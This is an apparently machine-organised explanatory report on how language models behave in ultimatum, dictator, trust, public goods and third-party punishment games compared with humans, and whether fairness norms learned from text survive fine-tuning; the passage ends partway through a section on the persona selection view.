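# Human Fairness and Reciprocity Norms in Language Models, and Whether They Survive Fine-Tuning

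## The games, the human results and the training of a language model

The ultimatum game is a bargaining experiment for two players. The proposer receives a sum of money and offers part of it to the responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Suppose the proposer has $10 and offers $2. A responder who cares only about money would accept, but many people refuse, giving up $2 so that a stranger doesn't get $8. Most proposers offer $4 or $5.

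Researchers now run the same game with language models, programs that learn to predict text and that developers then train further to serve as assistants. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) used prompts such as "You have $10 to distribute between yourself and a person", and collected a split and a reason from each model. Models often make fair offers in such tests. A model has no use for money, so its fairness needs some other explanation. The fairness may come from the human writing that the model learned from, and later training may have left it intact. Later training may instead have replaced whatever was there with behavior that people approve of. Or the model may hold no settled norm and follow the cues in its prompt. The question is which account fits the evidence and, if the norms do come from text, whether they survive later training.

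### The games

The dictator game is like the ultimatum game, except that the other player cannot refuse the proposer's division of the $10. Any gift must therefore have a motive other than fear of refusal, so researchers compare the two games to separate generosity from that fear.

In the trust game, the first player has, say, $10 and can send any part of it to the second. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player can return any part of the result. If the first player sends everything, the second has $30, and returning $15 leaves both better off than if the first had sent nothing. A purely selfish second player returns nothing, and a first player who expects this sends nothing. The amount returned measures reciprocity, which means answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with withdrawal or punishment.

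The public goods game extends the problem to a group. *Social norms and human cooperation* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2004) describes a version in which each of n players receives an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common project. The experimenter multiplies the total by a number m, larger than 1 but smaller than n, and divides the result equally among all players. Each unit contributed therefore returns only m/n units, less than one, to the player who contributed it. With four players, 20 units each and m = 2, everyone ends with 20 if nobody contributes and with 40 if all contribute everything. But a player who keeps the 20 while the other three contribute everything ends with 50.

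With two players and two moves, this becomes the prisoner's dilemma. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (Chan, Riché and Clifton, 2023) defines it by the order of four payoffs, T > R > P > S. A player gets T for defecting against a cooperator, R when both cooperate, P when both defect, and S for cooperating against a defector. If two players had 10 units each and the multiplier were 1.5, these payoffs would be 17.5, 15, 10 and 7.5. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect they get 10 each instead of the 15 each they would get by cooperating.

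In third-party punishment games, two people play a dictator game or a prisoner's dilemma, and an onlooker with their own money and no stake in the result can pay to reduce either player's payoff. In Fehr and Fischbacher's prisoner's dilemma version, each unit the onlooker spends takes three from the target. Giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce that of someone who acted unfairly is called costly punishment. A responder who refuses $2 in the ultimatum game does the same, but unlike the onlooker, the responder has a personal grievance.

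Small changes in a game's rules can change what a move means. In the ultimatum variant that Chan and colleagues wrote for language models, only the responder loses out by refusing an offer, and the proposer keeps their share. The researchers used this rule because they found it very hard to write believable stories in which the proposer loses out too. Refusal in this variant may express injured pride, but it does not punish the proposer, so refusal rates are not directly comparable with those in the standard game.

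### What people do

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) reported the first ultimatum experiment in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, using sums of 4 to 10 German marks. According to Falk's lecture slides *Experimental and behavioral economics*, seven of the 21 proposers offered half, and the mean offer was 37 percent. A week later, when the players had some experience, the mean offer was 32 percent, only two proposers offered half, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

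Later experiments found more generous proposers. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found a mean offer of 40 percent and a rejection rate of 16 percent. Raising the stakes from the smallest sum in the data to the largest, which was more than a sixth of a country's annual income per head, lowers the share offered by less than six percentage points. Surveys disagree about very low offers. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that acceptance quickly approaches zero below 20 percent of the pie, whereas *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports that students reject an offer of 20 percent about half the time. Proposers seldom make such low offers, so there is little data on the cases where the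 norm should have the most effect.

Oosterbeek and colleagues excluded experiments with hypothetical money from their meta-analysis. A language model always plays for hypothetical money, so the human averages that people usually compare it with come from a different kind of situation.

Students give less in the dictator game, where the recipient has no veto. According to Henrich and colleagues' summary, the most common gift is zero and the mean is usually between 20 and 30 percent, compared with 40 to 45 percent in the ultimatum game. Much of what looks like generosity in the ultimatum game is therefore an effort to avoid rejection. Dictator results also vary with details of the set-up. Engel's 2011 meta-study, the standard summary of these experiments, reported no significant effect from letting dictators take money as well as give it. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an atlas of replications,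 records that Zhang and Ortmann's re-analysis did find a significant effect of this option, but found the rest of Engel's results robust.

In public goods games played once, students contribute 40 to 60 percent of their endowment on average. In one experiment that Fehr and Fischbacher review, 44 subjects stated how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. Half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Another 30 percent never gave anything, and 14 percent raised their contributions up to a point and then lowered them. Even the conditional cooperators tended to give a little less than the others, so contributions fall when the game is repeated.

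Punishment reverses the decline in contributions. Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment, as Sigmund (2007) describes it, had six rounds without punishment, then six with it. Contributions fell in the first half and rose quickly to almost 100 percent in the second, even when the experimenters formed new groups each round and players knew they would never meet again. Under those conditions, a player who paid to punish a free rider improved how that person later treated others. In a similar experiment by the same pair, with ten periods of each kind, contributions started at about 50 percent of the endowment, and by the tenth period most players contributed nothing. Contributions jumped to 65 percent as soon as punishment became possible and kept rising.

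Some onlookers, or third parties, also punish. In the prisoner's dilemma version, 45.8 percent of 24 third parties paid to punish a player who had defected on a cooperator, and they spent 3.35 units on average. When both players had defected, 20.8 percent punished and the average was 0.58 units. People evidently see defecting on a cooperator as a breach of faith and mutual defection as closer to a fair response. Fehr and Fischbacher report in *Third-party punishment and social norms* that a larger share, almost two-thirds of third parties, punished unfair splits of money.

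Nearly all of these players were university students in industrial countries. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reports results from ultimatum games played in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, with stakes worth a day or two's wages. Mean offers ranged from 26 percent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 percent among the Lamelara, whale hunters in Indonesia, and rejection rates varied at least as much.

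| Group | Mean offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza, small camps (Tanzania) | 27% | 8 of 29 |
| Tsimané (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Orma (Kenya) | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 51% | 0 of 51 |

The selfish prediction failed in every society, but in different ways. Machiguenga proposers offered little and responders accepted it. Aché proposers offered half even though they faced no threat of refusal. The Au and the neighboring Gnau rejected offers above half about as often as low ones, which Henrich and colleagues attribute to a local custom in which a large gift puts the receiver in debt and in a subordinate position. They suggest more broadly that people facing an unfamiliar game look for a familiar situation it resembles and act as they would there. Orma players, for example, immediately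 recognized the public goods game as a *harambee*, the village collection for a school or a road, and contributed 58 percent.

The willingness to punish varies too. In Henrich and Henrich's *Fairness Without Punishment*, most villagers on the Fijian island of Yasawa accepted offers of zero, and they punished much less than American students did in identical experiments.

It is still unclear how much of this variation economic life explains. In the 2001 study, 68 percent of the variance in mean offers is explained by two rankings of the societies, one by how much people rely on markets and the other by how much their work depends on cooperation. Age, sex and relative wealth do not predict offers. But *Social preferences across different populations*, a pair of meta-analyses, reports both findings that offers in both games rise with market integration and Engel's result that dictators give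 less in more developed countries.

So a language model has no single human norm to learn. It could learn a mixture of norms, weighted by who writes and what they write about. If the 50–50 split dominates its output, that may be because students and industrial societies dominate the record. And if people choose a norm by asking what a game resembles, then a model is not less human merely because its offers change with the wording of the prompt.

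### Dislike of unequal outcomes, and the responder's threshold

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a simple formula for this behavior. They assume that some people, besides wanting money, dislike unequal outcomes, and dislike them more when they are the ones behind. For a player who receives x while the other receives y, utility is

U = x − a · max(y − x, 0) − b · max(x − y, 0)

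The number a measures how much a player dislikes being behind, and b how much the player dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that b is at least 0, below 1, and no larger than a. A purely selfish player has a = b = 0.

The formula yields a responder threshold, the smallest share a player will accept in the ultimatum game. Set the pie to 1 and let the responder's share be s, less than half. The proposer keeps 1 − s and the responder is behind by 1 − 2s. Accepting gives a utility of s − a(1 − 2s), and refusing gives 0, because both players then have nothing and are equal. The responder accepts when s − a(1 − 2s) is at least 0, which rearranges to

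s ≥ a / (1 + 2a)

With a $10 pie and a = 1, the threshold is one third of the pie, so the responder rejects anything below $3.33. The threshold is $2.50 when a = 0.5 and $4.44 when a = 4. It stays below $5 however large a becomes, so the responder never rejects an equal split. The responder also accepts any offer above half, because with b below 1 the dislike of being ahead never cancels the whole gain. The theory therefore doesn't explain why some Au and Gnau responders rejected such offers.

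Proposers' motives are harder to infer from their offers. A selfish proposer who knows that the responder has a = 1 offers $3.33. One who does not know will offer somewhat more, to be safe. An offer of $4 can therefore come from a fair-minded proposer or a cautious selfish one, so the dictator game is the better test of b. In that game, passing on a dollar costs the dictator a dollar and narrows the gap by two, so the formula predicts that a dictator gives exactly half if b is above one half and nothing if b is below it. Many real dictators give something in between, and Fehr and Schmidt concede that some people's dislike of being ahead is probably not linear.

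Under the same formula, a player who is behind will pay $1 to punish if this takes at least (1 + a)/a dollars from the other player, which is $2 when a = 1 and $1.25 when a = 4. The formula implies that nobody would pay $1 to take away only $1, because the gap would not change. Fehr and Fischbacher report that people do this, and conclude that most of them are retaliating against an unfair act rather than evening out the money. The formula also has no term for inequality between two other people, which is what an onlooker sees. It summarizes well which offers people refuse but doesn't explain well why they punish, so a language model could match human thresholds without having human motives.

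### The training stages

Training a language model begins with pretraining on a very large body of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is small if the model was merely unsure and very large if the model gave the actual token a probability near zero. The result is a base model, which only continues text.

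A base model can pick up a fairness norm in this way, meaning a regular tendency to offer near-equal splits and to treat very unequal ones as wrong. People write about sharing, cheating and getting even in novels, advice columns and court reports, and a model that predicts such writing well has to predict who will feel wronged. The training text also includes the economics papers on these games. Araujo and Uhlig considered whether models copy answers from those papers and judged from the models' stated reasons that this plays little or no role. Those stated reasons are weak evidence, since a model can reproduce a pattern without mentioning its source.

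Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually starts with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of requests and good answers. The objective is still to predict the next token, but the text is now a curated set of answers, so the model learns to answer a question where a base model might have continued with more questions. This training could change how the model divides $10 even if none of the examples mention money or sharing. The model learns to answer as a helpful speaker, who may divide the money differently from the average author on the internet.

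Preference tuning then trains the model toward answers that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for differing greatly from the model it started as. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model to raise the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

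Many recent models also go through reasoning training, which is reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. The reward often comes from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct or a program passes its tests. Such a reward doesn't measure fairness, so any effect on giving or punishing would be a side effect of learning to solve these problems.

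### How preference tuning reshapes a set of offers

Preference tuning has an idealized solution that makes the dispute over inherited norms more exact. Developers want a high average reward, but also want the tuned model to stay close to the model they started from. If they measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and weight it by a number t, there is a unique best compromise. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, state it in a form equivalent to

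tuned probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / t)

The sign ∝ means that one rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger t penalizes movement more and keeps the model closer to its starting point, so a small t means strong tuning. "Base probability" is the probability under the model before this stage, which in practice has often already been through instruction tuning.

Suppose a model offers $5, $3 or $1 out of $10 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model scores these offers 1, 0 and −1. With t = 1, the three products are 0.5 × 2.718 = 1.359, 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 and 0.2 × 0.368 = 0.074. Dividing each product by their sum, 1.733, gives the tuned probabilities. With t = 0.25, the multipliers become exp(4), 1 and exp(−4), or about 54.6, 1 and 0.018.

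| Offer | Base probability | Reward | Tuned, t = 1 | Tuned, t = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| $3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| $1 | 0.20 | −1 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |

The mean offer rises from $3.60 to $4.48 and then to $4.98. In this example, the untuned model's offers vary somewhat like those of a human population, while the strongly tuned model makes the same fair offer nearly every time. One could say that the norm survived, since the equal split was the most likely offer throughout, or equally that tuning nearly eliminated the other offers.

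If the reward model instead scores all three offers the same, the probabilities stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 however small t is, so preference tuning doesn't change behavior that raters are indifferent to. If the reward model scores stingier offers higher, at −1, 0 and 1, the probability of the $5 offer falls to 0.18 at t = 1 and below 0.001 at t = 0.25, where the $1 offer has a probability of 0.97. The base model's preference for fairness has only a small effect here, keeping the $5 offer more likely than the $1 offer only while t stays above about 2.2. An offer with a base probability of exactly zero would stay at zero under any reward.

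For any two offers, tuning multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(difference in reward / t). The tuned model alone shows only the product of the base ratio and this factor, not the two separately. If a finished assistant offers half 99 times in 100, this could result from a mild base preference and a strong reward, or from a strong base preference and no reward at all. Comparing a base model with its tuned version is therefore stronger evidence than any number of tests on finished assistants. When both versions are available, t times the logarithm of tuned over base probability gives the reward that would account for the change, up to a constant. Christian and colleagues point out that, under mild conditions, this works for any pair of models, whatever training actually separates them.

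Real training only approximates this solution, and the two factors are less independent than they appear in the formula, because developers normally build the reward model from a language model. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked value-laden words differently from those built on Google's Gemma, even when the preference data and training procedure were identical, and they traced the difference to the pretrained models. Some of the effects of pretraining may therefore enter through the reward as well.

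### Playing and predicting

Studies of language models in these games measure either the model's own choices or its predictions of what people choose. Chan and colleagues did the first, giving the model the role of proposer or responder and having it choose a move. In studies of prediction, the model assigns probabilities to the moves people make. Chan and colleagues contrast their approach with that of Aher and colleagues, who used models to simulate many different human participants in classic experiments. Some prompts fall between the two kinds. Araujo and Uhlig also had models advise a person on what to offer, so the model had to predict how the responder would react and judge what the person should want.

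For a base model, playing a game and predicting how people play it are nearly the same task, because the model chooses a move by continuing a text in which somebody chooses one. Preference tuning makes the tasks different. Suppose people offer $5, $3 and $1 with frequencies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The untuned model in the example then forecasts them perfectly, with an average penalty of 1.03 on the logarithmic scale used in pretraining. The model tuned at t = 0.25 makes fairer offers than the people it learned from, but if it gave its own offer probabilities as a forecast, its penalty would be 3.15, because it assigns almost no probability to the $1 offers that a fifth of people make.

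## How closely models reproduce human offers and punishment

Some of the earliest evidence that language models can reproduce human bargaining comes from *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023), which tested how models respond to offers. The researchers gave five OpenAI models a short scenario in which, for example, Mr. Wagner has $10 and offers Ms. Huang $4. The text stopped just before Ms. Huang's decision, and the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to "accept" and to "reject" as the next word. They tested every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10 with 10,000 pairs of names. They had adjusted the wording beforehand only until the models reliably continued with one of the two words, so they did not choose the prompt for how human its results were.

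The largest model came close to the human acceptance curve, predicting that people almost always accept half or more and rarely accept $0 or $1. The smaller models predicted about the same acceptance rate regardless of the offer, so training on human text doesn't seem to be enough to reproduce this pattern. A model must also be capable enough to connect the size of an offer with how a person would respond to it.

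The predictions also depended on the names. For an offer of $2, the largest model predicted 60 percent acceptance when a woman made the offer to a man, and 20 percent when a man made it to a woman. Human experiments have found differences between the sexes, but not consistently, so the model may have learned a stereotype more than how people behave.

### What models accept

Aher and colleagues measured models' predictions about other people, but models that play the game themselves often behave differently. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked four models 100 times each for the smallest part of $100 they would accept, and compared the answers with those of people on MobLab, an online platform for economics games. GPT-4o named $1 every time. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B also named lower minimums than people do, but DeepSeek-V3 did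 not.

In the dictator game, the same GPT-4o gave away exactly $50 every time. This fits poorly with its responder threshold of $1 out of $100 under Fehr and Schmidt's formula. They assume that b, the dislike of being ahead, is never larger than a, the dislike of being behind. Giving away half requires b to be at least 0.5, but the $1 threshold means that a is at most about 0.01. The equal split looks human, but hardly any theory of human fairness would predict it alongside such a low threshold.

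*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, all small enough for a single consumer graphics card. Responders received a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points out of 100. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, while Qwen1.5 and Gemma-2 refused essentially all of them, even though the offers went up to an equal split. The average refusal rate across such a group could be close to the human rate even if hardly any individual model's rate is.

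Asking a model to portray a person can bring the threshold back. In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 to impersonate "a human called Jerry", and it refused offers below 20 percent. When Jerry was described as caring a lot about fairness, it refused unequal splits in general. Both results rest on only ten answers per offer.

### Generosity

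Models tend to give more than people when the recipient can't refuse. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen all gave more than people in the dictator game, but only Qwen offered more in the ultimatum game, where the recipient can refuse. People give less when refusal is impossible, and these models seem to reduce their offers less or not at all. Earlier GPT models showed a similar tendency. According to the evidence table in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), Brookins and DeBacker found GPT-3.5 fairer than human participants in the dictator game. Mei and colleagues, using data from 88,595 people on MobLab, found GPT models more concerned for the other player across the ultimatum, dictator and trust games.

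The small open-weight models vary more. Of the 12 that Bin Tareaf tested in the ultimatum game, seven offered close to half, three offered about a fifth, and one offered 60 percent. By the study's statistical test, only one model's average offer was within five percentage points of the human average of 40 percent, and none came that close to the human average in the dictator game.

Models can also overestimate the generosity of people. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, collected the instructions of 108 dictator experiments from 12 countries and asked GPT-4 how 1,000 people in the country concerned would choose. In the 94 experiments with standard rules, people had given away 30.6 percent on average. GPT-4 predicted 42.4 percent, and its prediction was too high in 74 of the 94. For 41 experiments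 the researchers could compare whole distributions:

| Share given away | People | GPT-4's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

GPT-4 put the three peaks in the right places, but it predicted too few equal splits as well as too few selfish choices. It overestimated only how many people give away most or all of the money, so an exaggerated belief in the 50–50 norm can't explain the error. GPT-4 also overestimated generosity under other rules. When dictators could also take money from the recipient, people took more than they gave on average, but GPT-4 predicted that they would give. When the only choices were all or nothing, 5 percent of people chose to "boost" the recipient, but GPT-4 predicted 36.8 percent.

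### Averages and spread

A model can match the human average and still give almost the same answer every time. Wang and colleagues measured the spread of answers in five decisions, four from the games in this report and one from a gambling task, as a fraction of the possible range. The spread was 0.231 for people, 0.218 for Llama, 0.110 for Qwen, 0.054 for GPT-4o and 0.030 for DeepSeek-V3. The study also used a kind of Turing test, in which a program draws one answer from the model and one from the human data and checks which is more common among people. GPT-4o passed in every game, while Llama, whose spread was closest to the human one, did worst. But a model that always gave the most common human answer could never lose this comparison, so passing shows that a model's answers are typical of people but is little evidence that they vary as people's do.

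How much a narrow spread should count against a model is debatable, since one person who played the dictator game 100 times would also vary less than 100 people who each played once. If the question is whether a model has a norm of its own, consistency is desirable. The narrow spread is a clear failure only when the task is to simulate a population.

Models released in 2026 still fail to reproduce the distribution of human choices in games. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. In one task, a model simulates how a human population plays the first round of various MobLab games. The score is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the simulated choices would have to shift, on average, to match the human ones, so lower is better. Resampled human data score about 2.0 against the original data. Gemini 3.1 Pro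 scored 21.3, the Sol version of GPT-5.6 scored 24.9, and Claude Opus 5 scored 26.7, about the same as the far smaller Qwen3-4B at 26.9. The best general-purpose model, DeepSeek V3.2, scored 16.9. Averaged over nine tasks that include personality surveys, Claude Opus 5 came closest to the human mean among the models examined in detail, but its answers had only 53 percent of the human spread.

### Onlookers who pay to punish

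*Outraged AI* by Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) is the largest direct comparison of punishment by people and models. It tested 1,017 people and 4,068 simulated participants, created by giving each of four models every person's age, sex and personality scores. Participants watched one player divide 30 points with another, either equally or in one of five unequal splits from 16:14 to 20:10. They had 10 points and could give up a required number, from 0 to 9, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Each participant decided whether to punish in all 60 combinations of split and points required.

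People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishment cost more, even though a point was worth only a hundredth of a yuan. The models punished more often overall, and their response to unfairness was close to all-or-nothing: punishment jumped between 15:15 and 16:14 and then stayed high. The odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. All four models gave the cost less weight than people did, although these two reasoning models were more sensitive to it than the other two. GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishment cost more.

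Punishment in this game takes all of the divider's points and leaves the recipient's unchanged, so punishing a 16:14 split widens the gap from two points to 14. Someone who wanted to reduce inequality would not punish that split. The models' behavior therefore looks more like a rule that any unequal split deserves punishment than like a dislike of inequality.

Part of the difference between models and people may come from asking participants to rate their feelings, which the main experiment did after they saw the split and before they decided. When Liu and colleagues ran the game without those ratings, they found less punishment. The ratings raised punishment more in GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 than in people, and about equally in o3-mini and people. The main experiment therefore probably overstates how much stricter than people the first three models are when nobody asks how they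 feel.

The evidence that models tolerate unfairness to themselves and the evidence that they punish unfairness to others come mostly from different models, so together they are weak evidence that the same models do both. DeepSeek-V3 is the only model in both this study and the one by Wang and colleagues, and as a responder it did not accept less than people did.

Models can also reproduce people's tendency to trust those who punish selfishness. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), agents built on a language model entrusted 22 percent more money to players who had paid to punish selfishness. The agents' punishment rate fell by 16 percent when nobody could observe the decision, so most of the punishment did not depend on reputation.

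### Punishment in groups

The public goods game tests whether punishment sustains cooperation, and in it models mostly stop resembling people after the first round. In ten-round games with four players, Bin Tareaf found that eight of 11 models made first-round contributions close to the human level of about half the endowment. People then contribute less and less, whereas seven of the 11 models ended higher than they began, three stayed at the same level, and only one declined.

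When players could pay to punish each other, final contributions fell in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison, whereas in human groups they rise. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment and did not change in the two that never punished anyone.

A possible reason is that the models punish the wrong players. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that players who contributed more attracted more punishment, except in a model with 32 billion parameters, which leaned toward punishing low contributors. People sometimes punish cooperators too, often in revenge for punishment they have received, but revenge does not explain the models' behaviour. The correlation between the punishment a player received in one round and dealt out in the next was between −0.13 and +0.12, and where the pattern was strongest,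 it was present in the first round, before any punishment had occurred. This is evidence against reciprocity in particular. A model may make a fair opening contribution without responding to what the others then do.

### Moods and refusals

In human studies, sad responders refuse unfair offers more often than happy or neutral ones, and disgust raises refusals too. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effects in Qwen3-4B. They induced a mood through the prompt or with a steering vector, a direction added to a model's internal activations to push its behavior toward a trait. The model refused more unfair offers under sadness and disgust. It also gave more in the dictator game under sadness, as people do in human studies.

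Across the study's wider set of tasks, prompted emotions often produced extreme behavior, while steering vectors had milder, more human-like effects but worked less reliably. For example, when the prompt told the model that it was afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. The model's written reasoning stayed calm when the emotion came from the prompt, and the model treated the emotion as a premise for working out the appropriate choice. Tak and colleagues suggest that the model was applying a folk theory of what emotions do to people. If so, the match with human data may show that the model has learned how sad responders behave, rather than that anything like sadness changes how it weighs an offer.

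### The recall objection

Models' training data includes papers on these games, so in every result so far, a model that refuses $2 could be applying a norm or reproducing what the papers say responders do. The difference matters because recalling published results would help little in a dispute over rent or credit that looks nothing like an experiment. Aher and colleagues acknowledged that their models' training data almost certainly included descriptions of the experiments being simulated. They wrote new material for three of their four studies, but left the ultimatum game in its familiar form.

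*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) challenges a claim that groups of models spontaneously form conventions in the naming game, where two players win points if they choose the same word. Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models and asked whether the setup resembled anything in social science. Most recognized a coordination game and knew the best move, and many predicted how the whole group would end up. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that observation alone cannot distinguish such behavior from recall. They doubt that disguising the game helps, because its structure remains recognizable, and they think a convincing test would need a game that no model has seen. They also note that people have a similar problem, because economics students reach the textbook outcome of coordination games more often than others do.

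*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) labels the moves in its 38 games with random pairs of neutral letters, such as J and F, so that words like "cooperate" can't prompt a remembered answer, but the payoffs still identify the game. Even so, a model that recognizes a game may not use that knowledge when it plays. Bin Tareaf asked models outside the game whether they recognized the experiment and found that recognition predicted none of the measured behavior.

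The GPT-4 predictions collected by Capraro and colleagues offer another check on whether the model was retrieving published results. If it was, it should have been more accurate on famous experiments and on those published before its training data ended in 2021, but neither citation count nor publication year made a significant difference. Its average prediction was also 12 points too high, and retrieved results should have been closer.

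A more demanding test changes the payoffs so that the published answer is wrong. Bin Tareaf altered the ultimatum game so that a responder who refuses an offer receives 40 points. A responder who wants the most points should refuse anything below 40, while one who repeats the usual human pattern would refuse only offers below about a third of the total. Offers of 33 and 37 points distinguish the two. Models rarely make such offers when they play against copies of themselves, so the study used a fixed schedule of offers.

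| What happened to the responder threshold when refusal paid 40 | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Moved to where the payoffs require it | 1 |
| Moved part of the way | 2 |
| Moved in the wrong direction | 2 |
| Did not move | 3 |
| Appeared for the first time, near the usual human value | 1 |
| Never appeared | 3 |

The only model that succeeded was a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in the group. Qwen3-8B again accepted everything, taking 10 points when it could have had 40. Bin Tareaf regards Qwen3-32B as the clearest case of recall. It had no threshold in the ordinary game, but in the altered one it rejected an offer of 30 and accepted 33 and 37, which is close to the human threshold.

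Mild, constant generosity could also explain everything Qwen3-32B did, without any memory of human thresholds. Suppose the proposer still gets nothing after a refusal, as in the ordinary game, and the responder values each of the proposer's points at w of its own. Accepting an offer of s is then worth s + w(100 − s), and refusing is worth 40. The responder accepts 33 if w is at least 7/67, or about 0.10, and refuses 30 if w is below 10/70, or about 0.14. Any w between those values also implies accepting every offer in the ordinary game, which has no refusal payment. The test rules out a responder that cares only about its own points, but it doesn't distinguish generosity from recall of human thresholds.

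The same model, Qwen3-32B, provides better evidence of recall in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperation was always more profitable, it cooperated through the first nine rounds and then defected in 32 percent of final rounds. People often defect in the last round of the ordinary game because the other player can no longer retaliate, but in this version defecting gained nothing. Three of ten models showed this last-round defection.

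Apparent recall can also have a trivial cause, such as the order in which options are listed. In the naming game, six models agreed on a word almost at once when all the players saw the ten words in the same order. Bin Tareaf at first took this quick agreement for retrieval of a known result. When each player saw the words in a different order, the models still agreed, but most needed many more interactions.

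Models reproduce other famous findings badly, which is the strongest reason to doubt that recall explains much. A model that answered from the literature would behave more like people do. Declining contributions in public goods games and the benefits of punishment are among the best-known results in the field, and most models get both wrong. Another textbook result is that people ask more for an object they own than they would pay to acquire it. In tests by Tak and colleagues, Qwen3-4B does the reverse, and without an induced mood it shows little of the usual human aversion to losses.

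Recall explains some behavior in some models, but it is not a good general explanation of fair offers. Ruling out recall doesn't establish that a model follows a fairness norm. Six of the 12 responders in the altered game either kept the same threshold or never had one, and such models may be reacting to neither fairness nor payoffs. The altered game has also been tried only on small models, so we don't know from it whether GPT-4o or Claude Opus 5 would adjust their thresholds.

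### Why a resemblance does not identify its source

Even if a model passed all these tests, its behavior might not come from pretraining, because nearly all the models in these comparisons have also been through post-training. Capraro and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's optimism about human giving may come from the training text, or that RLHF may have encouraged a flattering view of people. Their data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

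Post-training can bring a model closer to human data. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.3 70B on about 649,000 records of behavior from games, surveys and research papers. This improved the match between the models' distributions of answers and the human ones by 46 to 63 percent. To someone unaware of the fine-tuning, such a model's human-like offers would seem to support the view that norms come from ordinary text, even though much of the resemblance came from later training.

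The training method matters as well as the data. BehaviorBench includes the Socrates models, which other researchers fine-tuned on social-science data, using supervised fine-tuning for one version and DPO for the other. In the simulated games, where lower scores are closer to human behavior, the supervised version of Llama 3 8B scored 16.3 and the DPO version scored 26.4. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the supervised version scored 17.9 and the DPO version scored 20.0.

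Later training can also hide a human pattern. In another experiment, Aher and colleagues had models simulate people guessing obscure quantities. Earlier models produced a spread of guesses, but in a later model most of the simulated people gave the exact answer to every question, including the melting point of aluminum. The researchers suspect that training for truthfulness caused this. Later training could have changed GPT-4o's responder threshold in a similar way. An assistant that always accepts $1 may have come from a base model that predicted refusal, so this unhumanlike behavior is no better evidence about pretraining than the assistant's humanlike equal split of $100.

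## The view that norms learned from text survive post-training

People who expect human norms to survive post-training often point to how little post-training a model needs. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports turning a base model into a capable assistant with 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens, whereas base models train on trillions. A base model can already write as a miser, a saint or a fair-minded neighbor. On this view, post-training is far too small to teach a new way of sharing, so it selects a character the model can already write, along with that character's norms.

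Anthropic, which develops Claude, calls its version of this idea *the persona selection model*. In this account, a language model is like an author who can write many characters, learned from the real people and fictional figures in the training text, and the assistant is one of them. The assistant can therefore show human traits that nobody explicitly trained into it. Models often seem frustrated when they struggle with a task, for example.

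On this view, developers who reward considerate answers select a considerate character, and considerate characters in human writing tend to split things evenly. This would also explain why GPT-4o gave away $50 of $100 but would accept $1, since both choices suit an obliging character who asks for nothing.

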